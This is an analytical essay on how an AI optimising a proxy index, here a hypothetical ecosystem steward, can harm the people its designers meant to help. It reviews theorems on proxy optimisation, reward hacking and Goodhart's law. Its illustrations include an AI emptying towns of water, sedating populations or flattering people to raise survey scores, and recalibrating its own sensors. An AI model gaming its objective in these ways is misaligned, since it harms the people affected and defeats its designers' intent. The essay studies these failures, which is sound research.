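A total also needs a zero point, a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Philosophers allow well-being to be negative, as for someone in unending agony. The survey's scale starts at 0, so if the steward added up survey scores, almost any extra person would raise the sum, however miserable they were.

Averages hide how well-being is distributed. Spain and India have almost the same mean in the study, 6.90 and 6.87, but scores are much more spread out in India, where the standard deviation is 1.90, compared with 1.40 in Spain. VanderWeele and colleagues publish a measure of inequality next to each mean for this reason. A steward scored on the mean alone would get almost the same score for either distribution.

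Adding up welfare can go wrong even within one life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a soul in heaven who must choose between eighty years of fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster, which feels faint pleasure for as long as the soul likes. If the human life is worth 100 units a year and the oyster's 0.01, the oyster's total overtakes the human's after 800,000 years. Many people would refuse the oyster's life at any length, though some accept it.

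A flourishing index is therefore a proxy too. VanderWeele and colleagues write that no assessment will ever fully measure flourishing, only aspects of it, and they call their own index somewhat arbitrary because one could always include other questions. They also asked people how much they value each domain. Using those answers as weights would make the index fairer, but an AI could still raise it without improving anyone's life. Two of the twelve questions are about how often people worry, and a mild sedative in the water supply would improve the answers. Another is about whether people always act to promote good, and an AI could raise that score by flattering modest people who rate themselves low.

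### Why stability looked like a good stand-in

The designers had reason to choose stability. People need food, clean water and protection from floods, and working ecosystems provide all three. When Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992 because the stock had collapsed, some 30,000 people lost their jobs, and many coastal towns in Newfoundland never recovered. Someone comparing fishing towns would find people better off where stocks had stayed steady than where they had crashed.

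But such comparisons cover only policies that people have tried. Governments have drained marshes and protected them, and some have moved villages to make room for a reserve. None has cut off the water to every town in a river basin to preserve its wetlands, so there are no data on how doing so would affect well-being. The existing data resemble the invented valley's records from before its turning point.

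The historical link between ecosystem stability and human flourishing is also looser than the cod example suggests. In 2010, Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues examined the "environmentalist's paradox", their name for the decades-long rise in average human well-being while most of the services that ecosystems provide declined. They found that the main gains came from food, because farming replaced wild land and fed more people. They also thought the harm to people might come later. If so, stability could still be a good guide to how people will do in the long run. But flourishing can rise as ecosystems decline, at least for a time, so the designers would have to explain why they expect the two to rise and fall together under an AI with far more control than any government has had.

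### GDP as a proxy, and value capture

Governments already guide policy by GDP, which adds up the market value of what a country produces and omits much of what people care about. It includes timber when someone sells it but gives no value to a standing forest. A steward told to maximise GDP would therefore tend to make the opposite mistakes from one told to maximise stability, such as draining the marsh for farmland instead of flooding the farms.

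O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that aligning AI with human values requires aligning the economy first. They write that companies developing advanced AI in an economy whose goal is endless growth will in effect train it to pursue growth, possibly at humanity's expense. They belong to a school of economists who want rich countries to stop pursuing GDP growth. Two of the school's reasons concern GDP as a proxy: production uses energy and materials, and extra income does little for well-being once people's needs are met.

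Economists dispute the claim about income, and the Global Flourishing Study partly supports both sides. VanderWeele notes that people in richer countries rate their lives more highly but report less meaning than people in poorer ones. The study doesn't claim that growth destroys meaning, and it suggests that the decline of religion in rich countries may explain much of the pattern. GDP seems to be a decent proxy for how people rate their lives but a poor one for meaning. O'Neill and colleagues have weaker support for their prediction about AI, because they reason from companies' incentives and have no example of an AI that acquired growth as its goal from the economy around it.

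People can also adopt a proxy as their own goal. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this *value capture*. Someone starts with values that are rich and hard to state, enters a setting that offers a simple, usually numerical version of them, and begins making decisions by the simple version. A man buys a fitness tracker to get healthy and ends up walking at midnight to reach his daily step target. A scholar who wanted to understand something starts choosing topics by how many citations they will bring. Nguyen argues that such numbers appeal to people partly because they are easy to share. A grade or a citation count means roughly the same thing to strangers because it leaves out the context that made the work good or bad.

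Something like this can happen to measures of flourishing. The Global Flourishing Study warns against treating its ordered list of countries as a ranking, because people in different places may understand the questions differently. Yet the Harvard Gazette's *More proof that money isn't everything* (2025) presents the "national ranking data" as the result that surprised VanderWeele most.

Value capture is a danger for the people around an AI that maximises an index, because the AI itself has no richer values for the index to displace. Designers who read the steward's monthly report for ten years might come to want a high stability score for its own sake, and would then see no reason to intervene while the score kept rising. Nguyen supports the claim that value capture occurs with examples and argument, but does not estimate how often it happens.

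### Proposals to aim AI at flourishing

O'Neill and colleagues would replace the single indicator with the *Doughnut*, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring marks the minimum people need in areas such as health and education, and its outer ring marks limits on pressures such as land conversion and water use. The goal is to get everyone into the space between the rings without pushing any one quantity to an extreme. O'Neill and colleagues say it is harder to imagine an AI ending up like the paperclip maximiser if it has this goal than if it is told to maximise GDP. They also want the Doughnut to supply indicators for the "Earth alignment principle", a proposal that people should develop and use AI to promote the stability of the planet for humanity's benefit.

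A steward with the Doughnut as its goal could not take all the water from homes, because water for people would be one of the minimums. In that respect the Doughnut is clearly better than the stability index. It still needs proxies, since someone has to measure every segment of both rings, and any good without a segment is left out. O'Neill and colleagues also describe a hypothetical future in which AI improves health and education but worsens employment and social cohesion. Their example shows how a set of indicators can reveal a trade-off that GDP would hide.

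Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues argue in *Positive Alignment* (2026) that alignment research has concentrated on preventing harm and should also aim at systems that support "human and ecological flourishing". The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They compare the field to psychology, which studied mental illness for most of the twentieth century before turning to what makes lives go well.

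They acknowledge that an AI that promotes flourishing, as they propose, can push people towards a narrow set of values and present this as kindness. They therefore warn against systems that treat well-being as a function to maximise, and argue that people should direct their own lives. Their abstract, however, speaks of "maximizing human flourishing", which fits badly with that warning. In their scheme, users choose what the AI helps them with, and someone who wants only an obedient tool can have one. User choice works best for an AI that advises one person at a time. It can't work the same way for an AI that manages a river, because the thousands of people along it can't each choose their own water level.

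Laukkonen and colleagues also pair human flourishing with ecological flourishing, as the steward's designers did when they assumed that one would lead to the other. When the two conflict, someone has to decide whether the ecosystem matters for its own sake.

### Whether people are the right standard

Some environmental philosophers would say that the steward's designers chose the wrong goal. In *A Sand County Almanac* (1949), Aldo Leopold wrote that an act is right when it tends to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community", and wrong when it tends otherwise. By the biotic community, or the land, he meant soils, waters, plants and animals, with people as members rather than conquerors. Stability is only one of his three terms, so the steward's index does not capture his ethic. A zoo that recovers quickly still lacks the relationships among species that Leopold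 meant by integrity.

J. Baird Callicott's essay *Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair* (1980) gave an uncompromising reading of Leopold's maxim. He took the good of the biotic community as the ultimate measure of right and wrong, a position called *holism*. On this view, an individual's worth depends on what it contributes to the whole, so honeybees deserve more moral attention than rabbits, which feel more but are plentiful and easier to replace. Callicott applied the same reasoning to people, suggesting that there should perhaps be about twice as many humans as bears, allowing for differences in size. An AI steward that removed everyone from the towns would be doing much of what this view recommends.

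Tom Regan, a philosopher who defended the rights of individual animals, called such views "environmental fascism" in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). He imagined having to choose between killing a rare wildflower and killing a human being. People are plentiful, and the flower may contribute more to the community's integrity, stability and beauty. If it does, holism seems to allow killing the person. Regan's objection applies to any view that values individuals only for what they add to a whole, so it also applies to the steward's index.

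Callicott came to agree that this consequence was unacceptable. In later work he compared moral communities to the rings of a tree. People belong to families, then to nations and to humanity, and the land is the newest and widest ring. A new ring adds duties and leaves the older ones in place. When duties conflict, he proposed that those to closer communities come first, unless duties to a wider community protect stronger interests. The first rule forbids killing people to save wildflowers. The second allows a country to stop the logging of an ancient forest even though loggers lose their jobs, because they can find other work and the forest would take centuries to regrow. He also revised the maxim in the 1990s, after ecologists came to see constant change as normal in nature. His new version no longer mentions stability and says that people should disturb the land only at normal scales of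 space and time.

Callicott's revised view is much easier to accept, and it would condemn the steward for emptying the towns. But it depends on comparing the interests of loggers with those of a forest, and many philosophers deny that a forest has any. Joel Feinberg argued in 1974 that only beings with wants and aims of some kind have interests, and Peter Singer holds that a being must be able to suffer or enjoy things to have them. Harley Cahen added in 1988 that even the apparent goals of ecosystems may be by-products. A marsh returns to its old state because each reed and insect keeps itself alive, and nothing in the marsh aims at the return. On this view, the marsh's stability could still be valuable without being good for the marsh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction about a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good *for*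 the painting.

An individualist has no reason to count only human beings, because many animals can suffer. The most common theories of well-being apply to animals as well as people, and an AI that made humans flourish by filling the plains with caged animals would do badly by that standard. Stable ecosystems may do badly too. Suppose a frog lays 2,000 eggs in her life. If the number of frogs stays constant, the population scores very well on stability, but on average only two of her offspring grow up to replace her and her mate. The other 1,998 die young, and many starve or get eaten.

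The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1995) and the philosopher Oscar Horta (2010) have argued from such numbers that suffering may outweigh enjoyment in nature. Their conclusion depends on whether tadpoles and hatchlings feel anything, which nobody knows. It would also be an alarming guide for a steward, because an AI told to minimise animal suffering might conclude that the marsh should have no frogs, which a follower of Leopold would count as destruction.

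These disputes bear on what people mean when they call an AI's objective wrong. An objective can be wrong *by its designers' lights*, because it differs from what they wanted, or wrong *outright*, because nobody should pursue it. The steward's designers wanted people to flourish, so their index is wrong by their lights once the towns lose their water, whoever is right about the land. If strict holists gave an AI the same index and were content to see the same towns empty, that would not be a specification failure, though it would be an atrocity if Regan is right. An AI could also deliver the human flourishing its designers wanted while billions of animals suffered for it.

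The argument that a capable optimiser will ruin what its indicator omits applies to objectives that are wrong by their designers' own standards. It assumes only that the designers care about something the indicator leaves out, so it does not require deciding whether Leopold, Callicott or Regan is right. For the same reason, a method that made AI systems do precisely what their designers meant would not protect anyone if those designers were strict holists.

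## When maximising a partial objective ruins the rest

The argument's second premise is that the steward can bring about states that score higher on the stability index but are ruinous for people. The valley with 100 units of water has such states, but it is an invented example and could have been given any property. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out which combinations of goals and resources make this outcome unavoidable.

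### The model

The model describes a state of the world with L numbers, one for each feature that people care about, where higher is better. A *constraint function* C measures how much of the available resources a state uses, and a state is feasible only if C is at most zero. Increasing any feature takes more resources and so raises C. Each feature has a *lower bound*, a level below which it can't fall.

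True utility U rises with every feature, and proxy utility rises with each feature the proxy includes. The AI changes the state continuously, passes only through feasible states, and eventually brings proxy utility as close as possible to its highest feasible value. The model assumes nothing else about the AI's route.

The smallest version has two features, ecosystem stability E and human flourishing H. Let true utility be E + H, so that these designers value stable ecosystems in addition to people's lives. That makes the example more favourable to the index than the original story, in which only people counted. Let the resource constraint be

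2^E + 2^H ≤ 20

which means that each extra unit of either good costs twice as much as the one before. The numbers come from the philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), who used them for happiness and beauty. The best feasible state splits the resources equally, with E = H ≈ 3.32 and a true utility of 6.64.

### What happens to the features that the proxy omits

If the AI's proxy is E alone and the AI settles on a state, then every feature the proxy leaves out is at its lower bound in that state, by Theorem 1 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell.

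To see why, suppose that H can fall as low as 0 but the steward has settled at H = 1. It then has 18 units of resources for stability, which gives E = 4.17. Lowering H to 0.9 frees about 0.13 units. This doesn't change the score by itself, because the index doesn't include H, but using the freed resources for stability raises E to 4.18. H = 1 was therefore not the optimum. The same argument applies to any H above 0, so the optimum must be at H = 0. The general proof requires only that lowering a feature frees resources, and that the AI can use a small amount of them on something the proxy includes and thereby raise the proxy.

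The proof doesn't use true utility, so the theorem holds even if people are indifferent to an omitted feature. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the outcome may then not even be suboptimal. Neth's more worrying conclusion is that the theorem also covers designers who care about one thing and choose another as the proxy because the two have been correlated. This describes the original steward, whose designers cared about H and chose E. Past data may have shown E and H rising together, but the optimum still has H at its minimum.

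The table shows one possible route. The steward starts at E = 3 and H = 3, which uses 16 of the 20 resource units. It spends the remaining 4 units on stability, then begins to take resources from people.

| E | H | True utility | H lost per extra unit of E, at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 0 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 | 1.5 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 4 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 | 9 |
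| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 | 19 |

True utility ends up at 4.25, well below the 6 it started at. But a steward that starts from E = 2 and H = 2, where true utility is 4, finishes in the same place and so slightly improves the world.

The result is much worse if H can fall further. With a lower bound of −5, the steward stops at E = 4.32 and true utility is about −0.68. Compared with the last row of the table, it has given up 5 units of flourishing for 0.07 units of stability. At that point it is giving up flourishing for stability at a rate of 639 to 1, and it has almost nothing left to gain, because E cannot exceed 4.33 even if people get no resources.

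### How bad the outcome can get

Theorem 2 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives the condition under which there is no limit to this loss. The condition is that, for every level of true utility u, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint (ignoring the lower bounds) and have a true utility of at least u is *compact*. A set in this kind of space is compact if it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch out forever in any direction. Loosely, this means that any sufficiently extreme state of the world is either impossible or undesirable.

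The theorem states that this condition holds if and only if, for any proxy, any feature it omits and any u, maximising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or lower whenever the feature's lower bound is low enough.

For u = 0 in the example, compactness guarantees that one of the states with a true utility of at least 0 has the highest E. There, E is about 4.32 and H about −4.32. If H can go any lower, the steward can reach a higher E than any of these states offers by reducing H a little more. Since the steward keeps approaching the highest possible E, true utility must eventually fall below 0. The same reasoning works for u = −100 if H can fall below about −104.

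The condition tends to hold when each extra unit of a good adds less utility relative to the resources it takes. This happens with diminishing marginal utility or rising opportunity cost, both of which are common. The condition fails when the rate of exchange stays constant and favours the proxy. Suppose the constraint were E + H ≤ 5 and true utility were 2E + H. Giving up a unit of H would always allow another unit of E, which is worth twice as much. A steward that maximised E would therefore also maximise true utility, however low H could go.

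Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a simulated recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, all of which compete for users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. When the proxy consists of revenue and engagement quality, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it began. The same happens with every other pair of features. The simulation doesn't test whether real platforms work like this, because it assumes the theorem's conditions.

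### Two objections to the theorem

Neth objects that Theorem 2 shows only that maximising a proxy would do harm if some lower bound were low enough. The steward that starts at E = 2 and H = 2 satisfies the compactness condition and still improves the world, because H cannot go below 0.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell name low bounds as one of their two key criteria, whereas *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the earlier supplement with their proofs, names only compactness. But in both versions they claim that the AI's states will be "unboundedly undesirable in the limit", which doesn't follow if flourishing has a minimum.

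For a real steward, the lower bound would be the worst it could do to people. A steward in charge of one nature reserve could perhaps deprive the neighbours of some grazing land, but one that controlled a continent's water and food could cause famine.

Neth's other objection is that compactness excludes every utility function with a worst possible value. If true utility can never fall below some number, then setting u to that number includes every state that satisfies the resource constraint, and this set is unbounded because features can always be lower. But many people would accept a limit on how bad things can get for a finite number of people on one planet.

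He demonstrates the problem by replacing the true utility, E + H, with 1/(1 + e^−(E + H)), which confines the values to between 0 and 1 but keeps every state in the same order. The start at (3, 3) now has a value of 0.998, the end state with H at 0 has 0.986, and the end state with H at −5 has 0.34. The steward does the same things and people would rank the results the same way, but compactness no longer holds, so Theorem 2 no longer applies. A condition that depends on the choice of scale can't be the underlying reason proxies fail.

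### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth keeps Theorem 1 but replaces compactness with conditions on how states rank against each other. *Minimal Balance* requires that, in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one unmentioned feature is above its lower bound. Theorem 1 puts every unmentioned feature at its lower bound when the proxy is maximised, so the proxy's optimum can't be the best state. The example meets this condition because H is 3.32 in the best state.

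The steward's designers could hardly reject Minimal Balance, because they would have to believe that people flourish as little as possible in the best feasible world. A strict holist might believe this, but would then have a different true utility. The condition requires only one omitted feature that the best world doesn't minimise, so the designers can accept it and still think that many others, such as golf courses, should be eliminated.

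However, Minimal Balance is a weak condition, and it implies only that the steward misses the best outcome, as almost every government does. The steward that starts from E = 2 and H = 2 misses it but still does some good.

*Actual Balance* requires that some unmentioned feature starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Combined with Theorem 1, this implies that maximising the proxy eventually makes the world worse than if nobody had switched the AI on. When H has a floor of 0, the best state with H at its minimum has a true utility of 4.25, so the start at (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance and the start at (2, 2) does not. When the floor is −5, both starts satisfy it.

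People have drinking water today, and it is hard to think of a feasible world in which they have none and are better off, however healthy the marshes are. The same is true of food. The condition is doubtful for less essential features, such as the right to live in one's village, which some people would give up to save a river. But Actual Balance needs only one feature to meet the condition, and water and food are strong candidates.

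The comparison with the starting state is a weakness when the world is already changing. Suppose that, without the steward, fisheries and rivers would decline until E and H were both 1. Staying at (3, 3) would no longer be possible, and the steward's 4.25 would be better than the 2 that people would otherwise get. Designers who feared an ecological collapse could accept everything in Neth's argument and still switch the steward on. This would be a serious mistake if H could fall to −5.

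Neth also defines the *ideal proxy loss* as the highest feasible true utility minus the true utility at the proxy's optimum, or 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.40 in the example with a floor of 0. Finding out what people really value and maximising that instead is worthwhile if doing so uses up less than 2.40 in utility. With a floor of −5, which lets the AI do more damage, the loss is 7.32, so designers should be willing to give up about three times as much utility for a better objective.

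All these results describe the state that the AI approaches in the long run, but not how quickly it gets there. Neth notes that calculating the speed requires further assumptions about the route. In the table, the steward's first move helped people, and a steward that took two centuries to reach the last row might look like a success for several generations. A real system's speed would depend partly on how strong an optimiser it is.

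### Proxies that mention everything

If H is added to the index, the outcome still depends on how the index weighs H against other features. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with every feature people care about but weigh those features wrongly. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of states where no feature can rise unless another falls. When the set of feasible states is bounded, any state on this frontier can be the optimum of some such proxy, so the worst outcome that wrong weights can produce is the worst state on the frontier.

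In the example with floors of 0, true utility on the frontier is lowest, at 4.25, where one good has all the resources it can use. Suppose the index is wE + H, where the correct weight w is 1. If the designers set w at 3, the steward settles at E = 3.91 and H = 2.32, and true utility is 6.23. That is about 0.4 below the best possible and better than either start. The designers would have to overrate stability by a factor of 19 before H fell to 0. With these numbers, including people in the index protects them unless the error in the weight is very large. Under a different constraint, smaller errors could be harmful.

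Cross and colleagues also examined proxies that agree closely with true utility almost everywhere. They describe a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings, one of which makes two trains collide. An AI could value the other three settings exactly as people do and still value the collision most. They also prove that, when states form a continuous range, a proxy can match true utility to within any margin of error above zero, in any proportion of states below 100%, and still peak at the worst state. Their proof constructs this proxy by adding a spike to true utility at that state, thin enough that a test on sampled states could miss it.

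Nobody would design such a spike, and Cross and colleagues concede that their construction isn't very natural. They prove that catastrophic proxies exist but don't estimate how often training would produce one. Their result is mainly a warning about testing, because an index that tracked welfare in 9,999 of 10,000 valleys could still fail in the one the steward chose to copy everywhere.

The steward's designers made a more ordinary mistake when they rewarded a means to flourishing as though it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small error of this kind can have severe consequences. In its main example, an AI receives a large reward M for reaching the real goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can receive more. The designers also attach a reward of M/20 to a stage on the way to the goal. An AI that maximises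 its average reward stays at that stage permanently, because receiving M/20 in every period gives a higher average than receiving M once in a long while. A steward could likewise keep a river in perfect condition so that people can harvest from it, but never let them do so.

### When two reward functions can disagree

An AI chooses a policy, and many policies involve chance. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, therefore compare a proxy with the true reward function over a set of policies. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under one reward function and J₂(π) for its total under the other. The two functions are *hackable* if the set contains policies π and π′ with

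J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that a switch from one policy to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If there is no such pair of policies, the functions are *unhackable*. This happens trivially when one function gives every policy the same total. It also happens when the two are *equivalent*, meaning that they put all policies in the same order.

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each room equally but rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot follows a fixed list of rooms, the true and proxy reward functions are unhackable, because a list that scores higher on the proxy is never worse for the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, they become hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

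The safe case no longer holds when policies can be stochastic, meaning that they may choose actions at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic every day, and another cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on a coin toss. On average, the first robot earns more from the proxy (1 point a day against 0.5), but the second gives the owner more clean rooms (1.5 a day against 1). Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one is trivial or the two are equivalent.

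The reason is that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, where the weights are the rewards for those actions. If we plot expected reward against these frequencies, each reward function forms a hillside with the same slope everywhere. When two hillsides slope in different directions, some small step goes up one and down the other, and an AI that can adjust its probabilities slightly in every direction can take that step.

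Considering only policies that nearly maximise the proxy, or only policies that are almost free of chance, doesn't help, because both sets still leave room for small adjustments in every direction. But if the AI has a finite list of policies to choose from, every true reward function has some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a gap in this theorem by requiring that the policies' frequencies not all lie on one straight line, because along a line any two non-trivial reward functions either agree completely or rank the policies in opposite order.

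Suppose the steward must pick one of three management plans, which lead to the balanced state (3.32, 3.32), the degraded state (2, 2) and the state (4.25, 0) that leaves people nothing. The index and true utility rank the first and third plans differently. If the designers remove the third plan, both measures rank the other two the same way, but the designers would have to recognise the bad plan in advance. The theorem for finite lists guarantees that some safe proxy exists, but the designers might not have chosen it.

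Hackability is also a much milder fault than ruin. The definition counts any reversal, even one as small as the half a room in the robot's case. It also counts policies that do enormous good but score badly on the proxy, even though, as Skalse and colleagues point out, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They add that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. Given their theorem, the steward could very likely raise its index in a way that leaves people worse off, but how much worse off depends on resources, about which the theorem makes no assumptions.

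### When the omitted good survives

Theorem 1 assumes that every feature uses up something the proxy could use. If stability and flourishing draw on separate resources, the steward gains nothing by lowering H. Songs and friendships, for instance, need very little water. But the steward gains nothing by protecting H either, so accidents and side effects could still harm people.

Human flourishing does better when ecosystem stability depends on it. If ecosystems in the original example need people to look after them, so that E can be at most H + 1, the highest feasible E is 3.74, with H at 2.74 and a true utility of 6.47. That is close to the best possible utility, even though the index still doesn't measure flourishing. Theorem 1 no longer applies, because lowering H now reduces the stability that the steward can reach. The villagers who clear ditches in the marsh are in this position. If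 the steward builds machines that do their work, the extra condition disappears and the optimum returns to E = 4.25 and H = 0.

Land and fresh water rarely fit either of these cases. A hectare planted with wheat can't also be marsh, and in a dry basin the water that irrigates a farm doesn't reach the wetland downstream. The assumptions of Theorem 1 are therefore realistic for these resources, which are also the ones people can least do without. This makes the second premise plausible for a steward that controls most of a region's land and water and doesn't need the people who live there. The premise is weak if the steward still depends on their labour or controls only a reserve.

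## Why the gap grows with the strength of the optimiser

According to the third premise, a capable optimiser finds the ruinous states and prefers them. Whether it finds them depends on how many options it can search and how far those options lie from ordinary conditions. A weak steward and a strong one could therefore maximise the same index with very different effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes only where an AI ends up. Other research on Goodhart's law describes what happens to people as the search for a higher score gets stronger.

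### Four ways a measure fails under pressure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so selecting for a high score also selects for a large error. Suppose the steward finds the marsh with the highest stability reading and remodels other marshes on it. That marsh is probably good, but it probably also had mild weather while the sensors were recording, so the copies will do worse than its reading suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a high score.

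*Extremal* Goodhart happens when the search reaches conditions unlike those in which people observed the link. Sometimes the designers' model was too simple. If they had records only of valleys that sent 20 to 50 units of water to the wetlands, a straight line would roughly fit the benefit to people. A steward that relied on that line would send all 100. In other cases the relationship changes at a boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is wind speed, which depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer. For a town, the boundary might be the amount of water below which people have to leave. Because the change is sharp, this form is harder to anticipate than random error.

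*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the optimiser's own action breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. Rain fills marshes and also waters crops, so stable marshes and good harvests appear together in the records. A steward that pumps groundwater into the marshes raises the index but doesn't improve the harvest. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation. They also warn that planners who choose windmill sites from a model of wind speeds could build so many that the windmills change the wind.

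*Adversarial* Goodhart involves someone else with different aims. If the steward pays villages for steady fish stocks, villagers can raise fish in tanks and tip them into the lake before each count. Manheim and Garrabrant call such responses cobra effects, after the possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. People can also exploit errors without altering anything the sensors measure. If the steward gives extra water to the valleys with the highest scores, a developer can get that water for golf courses by building them where the sensors already read too high.

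These categories overlap. A steward that recalibrates its own sensors is a case of causal Goodhart if we think of the steward as the one pursuing the goal, and of adversarial Goodhart if we think of it as an agent working for designers whose aims differ from its own. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful, and that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. Economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 about statistical regularities that collapse when someone uses them for control, and random error alone need not cause a collapse. The adversarial form is the hardest to study in advance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) excludes it because the models in its experiments were too weak for such strategies, and cautions against extrapolating the results to models capable of them.

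### Choosing the best of many plans

The simplest measure of an optimiser's strength is the number of options it can compare. Suppose each plan for a valley has a true value V and an index score of V + X, where X is the error. If V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, they contribute equally to the spread of scores, so a plan's true value is on average half its score.

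| Plans compared | Highest score | True value of that plan | True value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

All the figures are averages over many such searches. As the steward compares more plans, the gap between the chosen plan's score and its true value grows from 1.1 to 3.4. The true value also rises, so people are better off even though the plan falls further short of its score.

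Bayes' rule can improve the choice when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose a plan for a well-studied river scores 4, with an error that has a standard deviation of 0.5. A plan for a remote river scores 5, but its error has a standard deviation of 2. The expected true values are 4/(1 + 0.25) = 3.2 and 5/(1 + 4) = 1, so the steward should choose the plan for the well-studied river, even though its score is lower.

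The index becomes less informative among the best-scoring plans. The correlation between score and value is 0.71 across all plans, but only about 0.30 among the top 1% and 0.22 among the top 0.01%. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that for normal distributions this correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call such cases benign, because value keeps rising without limit while the correlation fades. They show that this still holds if value and error are correlated, provided value varies more than error does.

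With normal distributions, each extra point of score also adds the same amount of value on average, whether the score is ordinary or extreme. Designers who tested the index on ordinary plans would therefore learn how it behaves on extraordinary ones too.

### When extreme scores come from error

The favourable result in the table depends on large errors being very rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are an example, since one day's crash can outweigh years of ordinary movements.

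A plan that scores 10 might have a value of 5 and an error of 5, or a value of 0 and an error of 10. If value and error are both normally distributed, the even split is about 72 billion times as likely. If value is normal but large errors follow a power law, under which an error twice as large is sixteen times as rare, the plan with no value is about 17,000 times as likely as the even split. Plans that score above 10 then have an average value of only about 0.3, and those that score above 100 average about 0.03.

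Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Suppose value and error are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above) and value has a sufficiently lighter tail, then the average value of plans scoring above a threshold approaches the average of all plans as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and value has no upper limit, the average value of plans above the threshold rises without limit instead.

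In the heavy-tailed result called "catastrophic Goodhart", the steward ends up doing no better than if it had picked a plan at random. That need not be ruinous, but a less selective steward would have done better. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit for errors with thick tails. If the index has a correlation of 0.99 with value, selecting fewer than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995, and a steward that picks one plan out of 10,000 is a hundred times more selective than one that selects the top 1%.

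Outcomes can be far worse when the error depends on value. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case in which value is never below 0 and large errors tend to occur where value is small. As the score threshold rises, average value falls to 0. In their example a lighter tail makes the fall faster, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which value falls without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of value. The error differs between levels only in its tail, which is thickest where value is lowest.

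Even normally distributed errors can mislead an optimiser if only some options have them. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that scores very good and very bad options correctly but makes such errors on middling ones. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling options, because a large error is easier to find than an equally large value.

### Which case an ecosystem index resembles

None of these researchers tested their theorems on ecological data, so the answer depends on how well an ecosystem index fits the theorems' conditions. Averaging is a reason to expect light tails, because if thousands of sensors make independent errors of similar size, their average error will be close to normal. But a fault in the software that interprets satellite images would affect every valley at once, and averaging wouldn't remove it.

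The formula also matters, because a ratio can produce extreme values when its denominator is close to zero. Suppose the designers measure stability as the mean of a fish stock divided by its standard deviation. A wild stock of 9, 10 and 11 tonnes scores 10. A stock that the steward keeps in tanks at 10 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 0.01, scores 1,000. Leung's team found that a real index of nature, the Living Planet Index, can also depend on a few extremes.

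Designers could cap the index at 100, because a bounded score can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding a reward can create a new mistake. They give the example of a share-trading AI that has no incentive to consider huge gains or losses once its designers clip the reward. A steward whose index had a floor of 0 for each region would likewise be indifferent between a collapsed lake and a collapsed ocean if both scored 0.

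The assumption of independence is the biggest problem for the steward. The "error" here is the difference between the index and human flourishing, and much of it is water that people have lost, as in the valley with 100 units. The largest errors therefore occur where people have the least water. This is closer to the cases in which value falls to its minimum than to a sensor that is sometimes wrong.

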